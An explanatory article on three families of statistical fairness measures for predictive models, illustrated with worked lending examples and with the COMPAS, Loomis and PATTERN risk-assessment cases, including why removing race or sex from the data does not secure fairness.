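# Three families of fairness measures for predictive models, and what removing race or gender from the data does not fix

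## What the three families of measures require

Fairness measures are statistical tests of how a predictive model treats different groups of people. Courts, banks, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use such models to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend, default on a loan, fall ill, do well in a job or claim money wrongly, and they act on the estimate. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race, gender or nationality, that should not put anyone at an unfair disadvantage. The obvious precaution is to delete that attribute from the data before building the model. Whether deletion works depends on what "fair" means, and researchers have defined the word mathematically in many ways.

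Most of the definitions fall into three families. Measures of disparate treatment require that a model's output not depend on the sensitive attribute or on stand-ins for it. Measures of classification parity mostly require that errors be equally frequent in each group. Calibration requires that a score, such as 30%, correspond to the same risk whoever receives it. Deleting the sensitive attribute guarantees that a model meets the simplest version of the disparate treatment requirement, but it guarantees nothing about error rates or calibration and can make either worse.

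Such definitions go back to the 1960s and 1970s, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 set off a long argument over whether school and employment tests were fair. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) identifies criteria from those years that are mathematically identical to ones machine-learning researchers published some forty years later. The division into three families comes from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018). The 2023 version, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, uses two families instead and discusses calibration alongside the removal of sensitive attributes.

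### From past records to a decision

To build a risk model that predicts default, a bank collects records of its past loans. For each borrower, the records include what the application showed (income, debts, years of credit history) and whether the borrower later paid. The features, X, are everything the model may use apart from the sensitive attribute, A. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who paid. A learning algorithm searches for a function s that turns the features into a number as close as possible to the outcome across all the records. One common method, least squares, picks the function with the smallest sum of (s(x) − y)² over the records.

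Since Y is only ever 0 or 1, the number that minimises squared error for a batch of borrowers with identical features is the share of them who defaulted. If 12 out of 100 such borrowers defaulted, the best score is 0.12. The ideal score for features x is therefore the true risk,

r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x),

or in words, the probability of the outcome given these features. *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, likens this function to a lookup table. No bank can fill in the table by counting, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and most combinations have never walked through the door. The model fills the gaps by generalising from similar borrowers. Its score, S = s(X), is an estimate of the true risk, and sometimes a poor one.

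Y is also only the recorded outcome, which can differ from the outcome that matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias when the difference is unequal across groups. Police records, for example, show arrests, not crimes. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will overstate that group's offending. Measures that compare predictions with Y cannot detect label bias, because they treat Y as the true outcome.

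To turn a score S into a decision D, someone has to pick a cut-off t and act on the people who score at or above it, so that D is 1 if S ≥ t and 0 otherwise. Acting may mean refusing a loan, detaining a defendant before trial or offering a patient a test, so being flagged (D = 1) is bad for some people and good for others. A false positive in lending is a creditworthy person who is refused a loan, while in medical screening it is a healthy person who is offered a test.

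### Disparate treatment, as a measure and in law

In its simplest version the measure requires that changing a person's group, with every other feature held still, never changes the decision. If d is the rule that produces D, then

d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for every x and every pair of groups a and a′.

One requirement is called anti-classification, blinding or fairness through unawareness. A blind model, which leaves out the sensitive attribute, meets it automatically if everyone faces the same cut-off. An aware model, which includes the attribute, will usually fail it.

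Stronger versions also forbid proxies, which are permitted inputs, such as postcode, that carry information about the sensitive attribute. Proxies are hard to define. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that nearly every feature in common use correlates at least a little with group membership, and that some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Weak correlations also add up. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit reveals very little, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar clues, which together can identify gender with high accuracy. If the attribute helped a model to predict, and someone deletes it from a large dataset, the learning algorithm can reconstruct it from the remaining features and learn practically the same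 function, while still satisfying the formula.

Some researchers have tried to close that gap with causal definitions. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group and had their schooling, test scores and so on changed accordingly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their preparation.

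The family takes its name from US law, where disparate treatment means intentional discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids an employer to reject someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Employers seldom state such a reason, so courts infer intent. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes one common procedure. The rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected class and was qualified, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. To win, the applicant has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

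A court looks for a motive, while the formula tests whether a decision depends on recorded race or gender, so a decision can fail either test and pass the other. An employer who screens applicants by first name to avoid hiring women never uses the gender field, so he passes the simple formula while discriminating on purpose. A hospital that adds race to a risk model to improve its predictions fails the formula without any hostile intent, though US law still closely scrutinizes explicit racial classification. *Relative notions of fairness*, also from the textbook, avoids using legal vocabulary for statistical ideas because those terms have precise meanings in law.

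Disparate impact, the other legal doctrine, holds that an unjustified harmful effect on a group can be unlawful even without intent or explicit use of the attribute. It stems from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which severely limited Black employees' chances and had little to do with job performance. The Court found the requirement illegal regardless of the company's motive. The same gap in promotions would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma.

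A disparate impact case starts with a disproportionate difference in selection rates. The employer may then offer a business justification, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would have served the employer's aims. Some computer scientists unfortunately use "disparate impact" to mean unequal rates, although a difference in rates does not decide the case by itself. The doctrine rests mainly on statutes covering specific areas such as employment and housing, and it is under political pressure. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the federal employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional, though private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

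### Classification parity

Everything in this family starts from the confusion matrix, a two-by-two count of decisions against outcomes. An auditor draws up one for each group.

| | Y = 1 (has the outcome) | Y = 0 (does not) |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 (flagged) | true positives (TP) | false positives (FP) |
| D = 0 (not flagged) | false negatives (FN) | true negatives (TN) |

Several rates follow from the four counts. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom the rule flags. The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of people with the outcome whom the rule does not flag. The positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), is the share of unflagged people who do not have it. The base rate, (TP + FN) divided by everyone in the group, is the share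 of the group that has the outcome, and it does not depend on the model.

Classification parity means that some chosen rate is equal across groups. Its best-known members are the following.

- Demographic parity requires that each group receive the positive decision equally often: Pr(D = 1 | A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | A = b).
- Equal false positive rates: Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).
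- Equal false negative rates: Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates at once.
- Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values: Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b).

*Classification* uses "equal opportunity" to mean equal false negative rates, while Corbett-Davies and Goel use it to mean equal false positive rates. The definitions probably differ because either repayment or default can count as the "positive" outcome, and swapping them swaps the two kinds of error. Under both definitions, people who deserve the good decision should get it equally often in every group.

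Auditors also compare the area under the curve (AUC) across groups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUC doesn't require a cut-off, but Corbett-Davies and Goel still count equal AUCs as a form of classification parity.

Demographic parity is the only one of the three that ignores Y, so a company can satisfy it while choosing badly from one group. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record because of how the company selected them. Error-rate measures avoid this problem by comparing people with the same outcome, such as creditworthy applicants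 from each group. They also show who is harmed by the model's mistakes, which is the main argument for using them.

### Calibration

Calibration turns the conditioning around. Instead of taking people with the same outcome and comparing their decisions, an auditor takes people with the same score and compares their outcomes:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) for every score s.

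If 40% of the men with a score of 7 go on to reoffend, then 40% of the women with a score of 7 should as well. This is calibration as equal meaning, which *Classification* calls sufficiency. Nothing in it requires the 7 to be a probability. A stricter demand is that the score equal the observed frequency in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group a.

Under the stricter demand, 40% of the people with a score of 0.4 must have the outcome in every group. This adds little to the demand that a score have equal meaning across groups, because a score that meets the weaker demand can be converted to meet the stricter one by replacing each value with its outcome rate, so that every 7 becomes 0.4. One conversion table works for everybody because the rate is the same in all groups. Checking the score only against the population as a whole is a much weaker test than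 either. Suppose that 30% of all the people with a score of 0.3 default, but the rate is 20% in one group and 40% in another of the same size. The score is accurate on average, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

Models are often calibrated even when no one designs them to be, because learning algorithms approximate the true risk, and the true risk is calibrated for any group that the inputs identify. If two groups with the same features have different risks, and the model can't tell the groups apart, it will give them the same score even though their risks differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treat blindness and miscalibration as equivalent in practice, so their 2023 version no longer lists calibration as a separate family. That equivalence seems too strong a claim for large datasets, where the other features can reveal the group anyway. To check calibration,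 they recommend regressing outcomes on scores and group membership together. A coefficient on group close to zero means that the scores carry about the same meaning for everyone.

A score can pass this check and still lead to bad or discriminatory decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that an upside-down score, 1 − r(x), has equal meaning across groups whenever r(x) does, yet a lender who refused applicants with the highest scores would refuse the safest customers. In their more worrying example, a bank wants to avoid Black borrowers. Black and white applicants within the same ZIP code default at similar rates, but Black applicants mostly live in ZIP codes where default is common. The bank bases its score on ZIP code alone and ignores income and credit history. The score does not use race and is calibrated, but it lets the bank refuse nearly every Black applicant, including many whom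 a fuller model would have approved. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

### Where the cut-off comes from

A threshold rule treats everyone above one level of estimated risk the same way. The level follows from what is at stake. Take a person with risk r and give a value to each cell of the confusion matrix: a benefit b(TP) for acting when the outcome would occur, a cost c(FP) for acting when it would not, a benefit b(TN) for rightly holding back and a cost c(FN) for wrongly holding back. The expected value of each choice is then

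acting: r · b(TP) − (1 − r) · c(FP)

not acting: (1 − r) · b(TN) − r · c(FN).

Acting is at least as good when r · [b(TP) + c(FN)] ≥ (1 − r) · [b(TN) + c(FP)], and solving for r gives

r ≥ t, where t = [b(TN) + c(FP)] / [b(TN) + c(FP) + b(TP) + c(FN)].

In many uses, this formula is simpler. Suppose acting always costs c and brings a gain of g if the outcome would otherwise have occurred, while not acting counts as zero. Then b(TP) = g − c, c(FP) = c, the other two terms are zero, and t = c / g. If early treatment of diabetes is worth 50 times the cost and inconvenience of the blood test, a doctor should test everyone with a risk of at least 2%. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants with at least a 50% chance of committing one.

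The formula for the threshold t does not include group membership. Membership may affect the risk r if it helps predict the outcome, but the same threshold applies to everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard this similar treatment of similar risks as the sound core of fair decision-making, but they list four conditions for it. First, the costs and benefits must be the same for everyone, yet detaining a Black defendant, for example, might do more social damage than detaining a white one. Second, the decision-maker must be able to act on everyone above the threshold, which a college with limited places cannot do. Third, one person's decision must not change the value of another's. Fourth, the score must be close to the true risk, which is hard to achieve.

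### Two groups and one score

A small example shows how the families differ. Two groups of loan applicants, *a* and *b*, have 100 people each. The score uses ordinary features, ignores group, and takes only two values, 60% (high) or 20% (low). Group *a* has 75 high scorers and 25 low ones, while group *b* has 25 high and 75 low. The score is calibrated in the strict sense, so 60% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers default in each group. These default rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Refusing a loan costs the bank two fifths of what it gains by avoiding a default, so t is 40% and the bank refuses the high scorers.

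| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| High score, refused | 45 would default, 30 would pay | 15 would default, 10 would pay |
| Low score, accepted | 5 default, 20 pay | 15 default, 60 pay |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share refused | 75% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 70, or 14% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50, or 10% | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 75, or 60% | 15 of 25, or 60% |

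The bank's decisions involve no disparate treatment, and they satisfy calibration and predictive parity. However, they violate demographic parity and equalized odds. An applicant who would have repaid is about four times as likely to be refused in group *a* as in group *b*. Deleting the sensitive attribute cannot help, because the score never used it and the cut-off was the same for everyone. The whole difference comes from the mix of risks, since three quarters of group *a* are at 60%, compared with one quarter of group *b*.

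Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A threshold rule applies the same standard to every group at the margin, the line between acting and not acting. Error rates average over everyone on either side of that line, so they depend on the shape of each group's risk distribution. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of distributions, the best threshold policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. They also show this in survey data on about 15,000 American adults. Testing everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without the disease, it would mean testing 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans.

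To equalise the false positive rates in the lending example, the bank could raise the rate in group *b* to 60% by refusing 40 of the 75 low scorers there, chosen by lot. On average 32 of those 40 would have repaid, so 42 of the 70 people who would repay are now wrongly refused. The false negative rates would still differ, at 10% in group *a* and 23% in group *b*. Equalized odds needs a lottery in both groups: the bank accepts about 18 of the high scorers in group *a* and refuses about 27 of the low scorers in group *b*. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 32%. But the bank now lends to some people with a 60% risk of default while refusing others with a 20% risk, and a refusal no longer implies the same risk in each group. Theorems show that this conflict between equal error rates and a consistent meaning for refusals is general for imperfect predictions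 when base rates differ.

Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this reason enough to give up on equal error rates as a goal, since decisions may end up worse for both groups. *Classification* defends measuring error rates, though not always requiring them to be equal. Thirty people in group *a* would have repaid but were not given loans, and publishing that number gives the bank a reason to look for features that distinguish them from the 45 who would have defaulted. With perfect information, both error rates would be zero in both groups, whatever the base rates.

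That defence is right about the incentive, but a false positive rate is a poor measure of how good the information is. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point with court data, and the bank example also illustrates it. If the bank discards what it knows about individuals and gives everyone the average risk of their group, the new scores are perfectly calibrated. All of group *b* now scores 30%, below the cut-off, so the bank accepts them all, including the 30 defaulters, and the group's false positive rate falls from 14% to zero. All of group *a* scores 50%, so the bank refuses them all, including the 25 people whose individual risk is 20%.

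## Women's reoffending scores when sex is left out

Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. A risk score that ignores sex therefore tends to overstate women's risk and understate men's. The best-known evidence comes from one county in Florida.

### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool sold by the company Northpointe. Defendants in Broward County answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with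 criminal records up to April 2016. For most of the analysis, reoffending meant a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or missed court dates.

Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward did not use it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women who scored seven reoffended at about the same rate as men who scored five, and this two-point difference held across the scale. (The 2018 version, by Corbett-Davies and Goel, gave lower rates for a score of seven, under 50% for women and over 60% for men.) If a judge releases people who score five and detains people who score seven, some of the detained women are no more likely to reoffend than the released men.

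*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica mistakenly applied a two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended. Its two-year files therefore contain too many reoffenders, and reoffending rates computed from them are too high. That mistake is unlikely to explain the gap between the sexes, because ProPublica also found a gap in a survival analysis, which allows for people followed for a shorter time. In that analysis, 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men.

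The other weakness is possible label bias, since police may be less likely to arrest women than men for the same conduct. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers often look at violent offences instead, where they expect the records to be more reliable. The gap between women and men is wider for those offences. According to Research Outreach's *Justice served* (2019), Melissa Hamilton of the University of Surrey found that 25% of the women rated high risk reoffended violently, compared with 52% of the men.

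An auditor who looked only at error rates would have missed all this. In *Fairness by Gender*, a notebook from a data-science course, Downey compared the sexes using ProPublica's two-year file. He first flagged everyone with a medium or high score, then looked for separate cut-offs that would give a flag the same predictive value for both sexes. Because the scores are whole numbers, he interpolated the cut-offs.

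| | Men, same cut-off | Women, same cut-off | Men, cut-off about 3.4 | Women, cut-off about 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% | 39% | 9% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 39% | 31% | 74% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 51% | 61% | 61% |

With the same cut-off for men and women, COMPAS came close to equalized odds, whereas in the better-known dispute over race its error rates differed. But the error rates for men and women were similar only because the scores overstated women's risk. The base rate was 36% for women and 47% for men, so accurate scores would have put fewer women above the cut-off, and women's false positive rate would have been well below men's.

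The scores probably affected who went to jail. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* compares similar defendants before and after Broward County adopted COMPAS, using more than ten thousand court records. It reports that after the change, defendants with low scores were much less likely to be confined than before, and those with high scores were much more likely to be.

### Why the blind score is too high for women

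If a model can't see sex, the best it can do for any set of features is to give the average risk of everyone who has them. Let m be the share of men among people with features x. The blind score is then

ρ(x) = m · r(x, man) + (1 − m) · r(x, woman).

Suppose that men with a certain criminal history reoffend at a rate of 60%, women with the same history reoffend at 40%, and 80% of the defendants with that history are men. A model that leaves out sex gives all of these defendants the group's average rate, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. That is 4 points too low for the men and 16 points too high for the women, because most of the group are men. A judge who detains everyone with a score of at least 50% will detain these women, although their risk is 40%.

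Suppose that among defendants with a second, slightly milder history, men reoffend at 50% and women at 40%, and 80% are again men. Everyone with this history scores 48% and is released. The judge is therefore releasing men with a 50% risk while detaining women with the first history, whose risk is 40%. Out of every 100 defendants with the first history, 20 are women, 8 of whom would reoffend. Releasing those 20 women and detaining 16 men with the second history instead would still prevent 8 offences, with four fewer people in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues similarly argue that in Broward, a rule using sex could detain fewer people, particularly women, and keep the public equally safe.

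The weight m is the share of men among people with the same features, not among all defendants. If the features strongly predict sex, m is near 0 or 1 and the blind score is close to the score from a model that uses sex, but a short list of past offences doesn't predict sex well.

Averaging may not be the whole explanation. ProPublica found that women were 19.4% more likely than men to get a medium or high score even after adjusting for age, race, prior offences, the current charge and whether they later reoffended. A score that depended only on those factors would not differ by sex after that adjustment, so other questionnaire answers may have raised women's scores. Hamilton suggests that Northpointe developed the algorithm mostly on men and left out things that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimisation, unstable relationships and parental stress. Adding such questions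 might narrow the gap without using sex, but the answers would also be sensitive information.

### When no blind rule can be the best

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every rule that ignores the attribute does worse than the best rule that uses it. The best rule is the one that produces the largest total benefit to everyone, assuming that the decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else and that there is no limit on how many people the decision-maker can act on.

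- The threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- Risks are spread continuously around the threshold, with some people just above it and some just below, whether one uses the blind estimate or the full one.
- The attribute adds information at every level of the blind score. Among people with the same blind score, the full risks vary by at least some fixed minimum amount.

For example, people whose blind score is right at a 50% threshold have an average risk of 50%, but some have individual risks above the threshold and others below it. A blind rule has to treat a man and a woman with identical features the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

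The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that it can be smaller than expected. If the reoffending rates of men and women with the same record differed by one percentage point, few decisions would change. The proof also doesn't count blindness itself as a benefit, so someone who believes that courts should ignore sex on principle can accept the theorem and still prefer the blind rule.

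### *State v. Loomis*

In the leading American case, a man named Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, partly because the tool took sex into account. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

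In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis. The justices reasoned that a tool that does not distinguish men from women will misclassify both, so using sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the courts. They added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. However, they held that a COMPAS score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and that any report that includes one must warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin.

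Northpointe keeps its formula secret, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it was one of the predictors. The state's lawyers said that men and women got the same assessment, and that the software then compared each person with a "norming" group of their own sex. The court did not settle the question, though the answer affects women's scores. A woman with a 40% risk of reoffending might have a higher risk than 70% of women but only 45% of men. If sex is a predictor, her score reflects the 40%. If the software ranks her among women, she gets a seven or an eight, while a man with the same risk, ranked among men, gets about a five. Norming of that kind would make women look riskier than equally risky men, which is the problem the court thought using sex would solve.

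The ruling also left the larger question of equal protection open. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state had statistics on young men's drinking, but the Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about a group override the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how governments may classify people. But Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin justices decided only the due process question.

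He then asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, advised against it. His office called the use of male and female reoffending statistics at sentencing "a serious constitutional question" but thought this was the wrong case to answer it (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis*, 2017). One reason was that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The Court declined to hear the case (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition*, 2017).

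### Objections to scoring men and women differently

A man with the first criminal history above scores 56% under the blind model and 60% under the aware one. The extra 4 points come from how often other men reoffended. He can't change his sex, and he may be one of the 40% who would never have reoffended. Many people find this unfair, and *Craig v. Boren* gives their view some legal support.

The usual reply, that a blind score also judges people by group, is correct. The woman's 56% score is based mostly on data about men. Other predictors, such as age, also judge people by group. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, with prior crimes and several other factors held equal, and nobody chooses their age. The Wisconsin justices accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not particular high-risk individuals.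 It doesn't follow that sex is as acceptable a predictor as age, and American courts examine government classifications by sex much more closely than those by age.

It is hard to predict whether sex-specific scores would survive that examination. A risk tool generalises less crudely than Oklahoma's law, which treated all men aged 18 to 20 alike, because it combines sex with a person's record and other details. But accuracy may not be enough. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who starts from *Loomis*, considers how well a classification fits its purpose, but also the constitutional ban on stereotyping and the exception that courts make for "real differences" between the sexes.

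Separate scores could also weaken public trust. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that they could give the impression that courts hold men and women to different standards, but reply that the same complaint applies to blind scores, perhaps with more justification, since a blind threshold of 50% can mean detaining women whose actual chance of reoffending is 40%. This reply addresses the charge of unequal standards better than the worry about trust, because anyone can see that a form asks for a defendant's sex, but it takes a calibration plot to show that leaving the question out is harsher on women. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the social and political benefits of blindness may sometimes outweigh its drawbacks.

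These objections seem strongest at sentencing, where a higher score could mean more punishment for the same crime. Loomis's presentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence. The objections are weaker when officials decide whom to release early or how closely to supervise someone, because those decisions are about future risk, and overstating that risk restricts people for no benefit.

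### Separate tools in federal prisons

Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how much supervision someone needs. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp found in 2016 that it strongly predicts arrests for both sexes but overestimates women's reoffending, according to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. The federal prison system instead scores men and women separately. Its tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), uses different points and cut-offs for each sex. Each sex also has one version for reoffending in general and another for violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners rated minimum or low risk on both versions can earn five extra days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes.

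The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Prisons were not yet using the tool, so the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from old records. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had been rearrested or returned to custody. Within each risk category of the general tool, though, the rates for men and women were much closer.

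| Risk category, general tool | Men who reoffended | Women who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% |

Unlike Broward's scores, the categories mean roughly the same thing for men and women. But the error rates differ widely. If medium and high both count as flagged, the false positive rate is 29% for men and 11% for women, and the false negative rate is 30% for men and 64% for women. The tool ranks both sexes equally well, with AUCs of about 78%, so the difference in error rates does not mean that it is worse at distinguishing reoffenders from non-reoffenders within one sex.

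Separate tools for men and women don't guarantee that a risk category means the same for both, however. On the version that predicts violence, 38.7% of high-risk men were rearrested for a violent offence within three years, compared with 21.4% of high-risk women, which is about the same as the rate for medium-risk men. Only about 1% of the women were rated high-risk, so their figure is uncertain. But the difference is in the same direction as in Broward, and it shows that the cut-offs need as much care as the model.

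PATTERN does not have separate versions by race, and the same score on its general tool corresponds to different reoffending rates across racial groups. Among men with equal scores, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The differences among women were similar, with Black women 7.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same score and Native American women 11.1 points more likely. On the violent tool, by contrast, Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score.

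The racial gap in false positive rates was larger among men than among women. Among men who did not reoffend, the general tool had flagged 41% of Black men and 19% of white men. For women who did not reoffend, the figures were 13% and 11%.

The National Institute of Justice calls the unequal predictions its leading concern about PATTERN, and the prison system is trying to obtain data on reconvictions to use in place of rearrests. Better outcome data could make the problem look worse at first. The general tool's predictions for Black prisoners are already too high compared with their rearrest rates, and if label bias inflates those rates, the predictions are even further above the rate at which Black prisoners actually reoffend.

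## Black and white defendants' COMPAS scores: equal errors or equal meaning

PATTERN's gap in false positive rates between Black and white men resembles one that ProPublica found in COMPAS in 2016, a finding that started the best-known dispute over fairness measures. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score, and ProPublica called the tool biased. Northpointe answered that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to be rearrested. Both calculations were correct, but within months researchers proved that no tool could meet both standards unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups had equal base rates. Deleting race from the data could not have resolved the dispute, because the COMPAS questionnaire has no question about race.

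### ProPublica's count

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that made the accusation, compares two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, as high risk, but she faced no new charges. It rated Vernon Prater, who is white, as low risk, but he later broke into a warehouse and stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

To find out how common such errors were, ProPublica kept the 11,757 people whom Broward County had assessed before trial. The reporters took each person's race from the sheriff's records and searched the county clerk's website for later cases, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 matches and found that about 4% were wrong. They used a two-year window because Northpointe's guide gives that period for the score. After they dropped people with too short a follow-up, 7,214 remained, of whom 3,696 were Black and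 2,454 were white. They counted anyone with a medium or high score (5 or more) as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
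| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 71% |

The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica flagged only high scores (8 to 10) instead of both medium and high ones. The rates were then 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. On COMPAS's separate score for violent reoffending, the false positive rates were 38% and 18%.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score after adjusting for sex, age group, prior crimes, the current charge and later rearrest. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, and two people who match on those few factors can differ on many others that predict rearrest.

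### The replies

Northpointe's researchers compared defendants with the same label instead of defendants with the same outcome. On ProPublica's counts, 37% of flagged Black defendants were not rearrested, compared with 41% of flagged white defendants, so a flag was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* calculates that accuracy as 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

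Two criminologists and a researcher at the federal courts' administrative office, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published an independent reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They checked calibration, as psychologists do when they examine educational tests for bias. Their data came from ProPublica's public files and covered 5,278 Black and white defendants for any rearrest and 3,967 for violent rearrest.

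| Risk category | White, any rearrest | Black, any rearrest | White, violent rearrest | Black, violent rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

Once a defendant's score, age and sex were known, race added almost nothing to the prediction of rearrest in general. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 70% for Black defendants and 69% for white ones. Within every score category, Black defendants were rearrested somewhat more often than white ones, which is evidence against the idea that their scores are too high. The blind score was plainly too high for women but, judged by rearrests, about right or slightly too low for Black defendants.

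The case for equal meaning is weaker for violence. A high violence score went with a 47% rearrest rate for Black defendants and a 38% rate for white defendants. Flores and colleagues call the remaining effect of race on violent rearrest insignificant, but in their results, adding race improves the model's fit by 5.15 on the chi-squared scale, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the customary 5% level. They argue for a stricter test in large samples.

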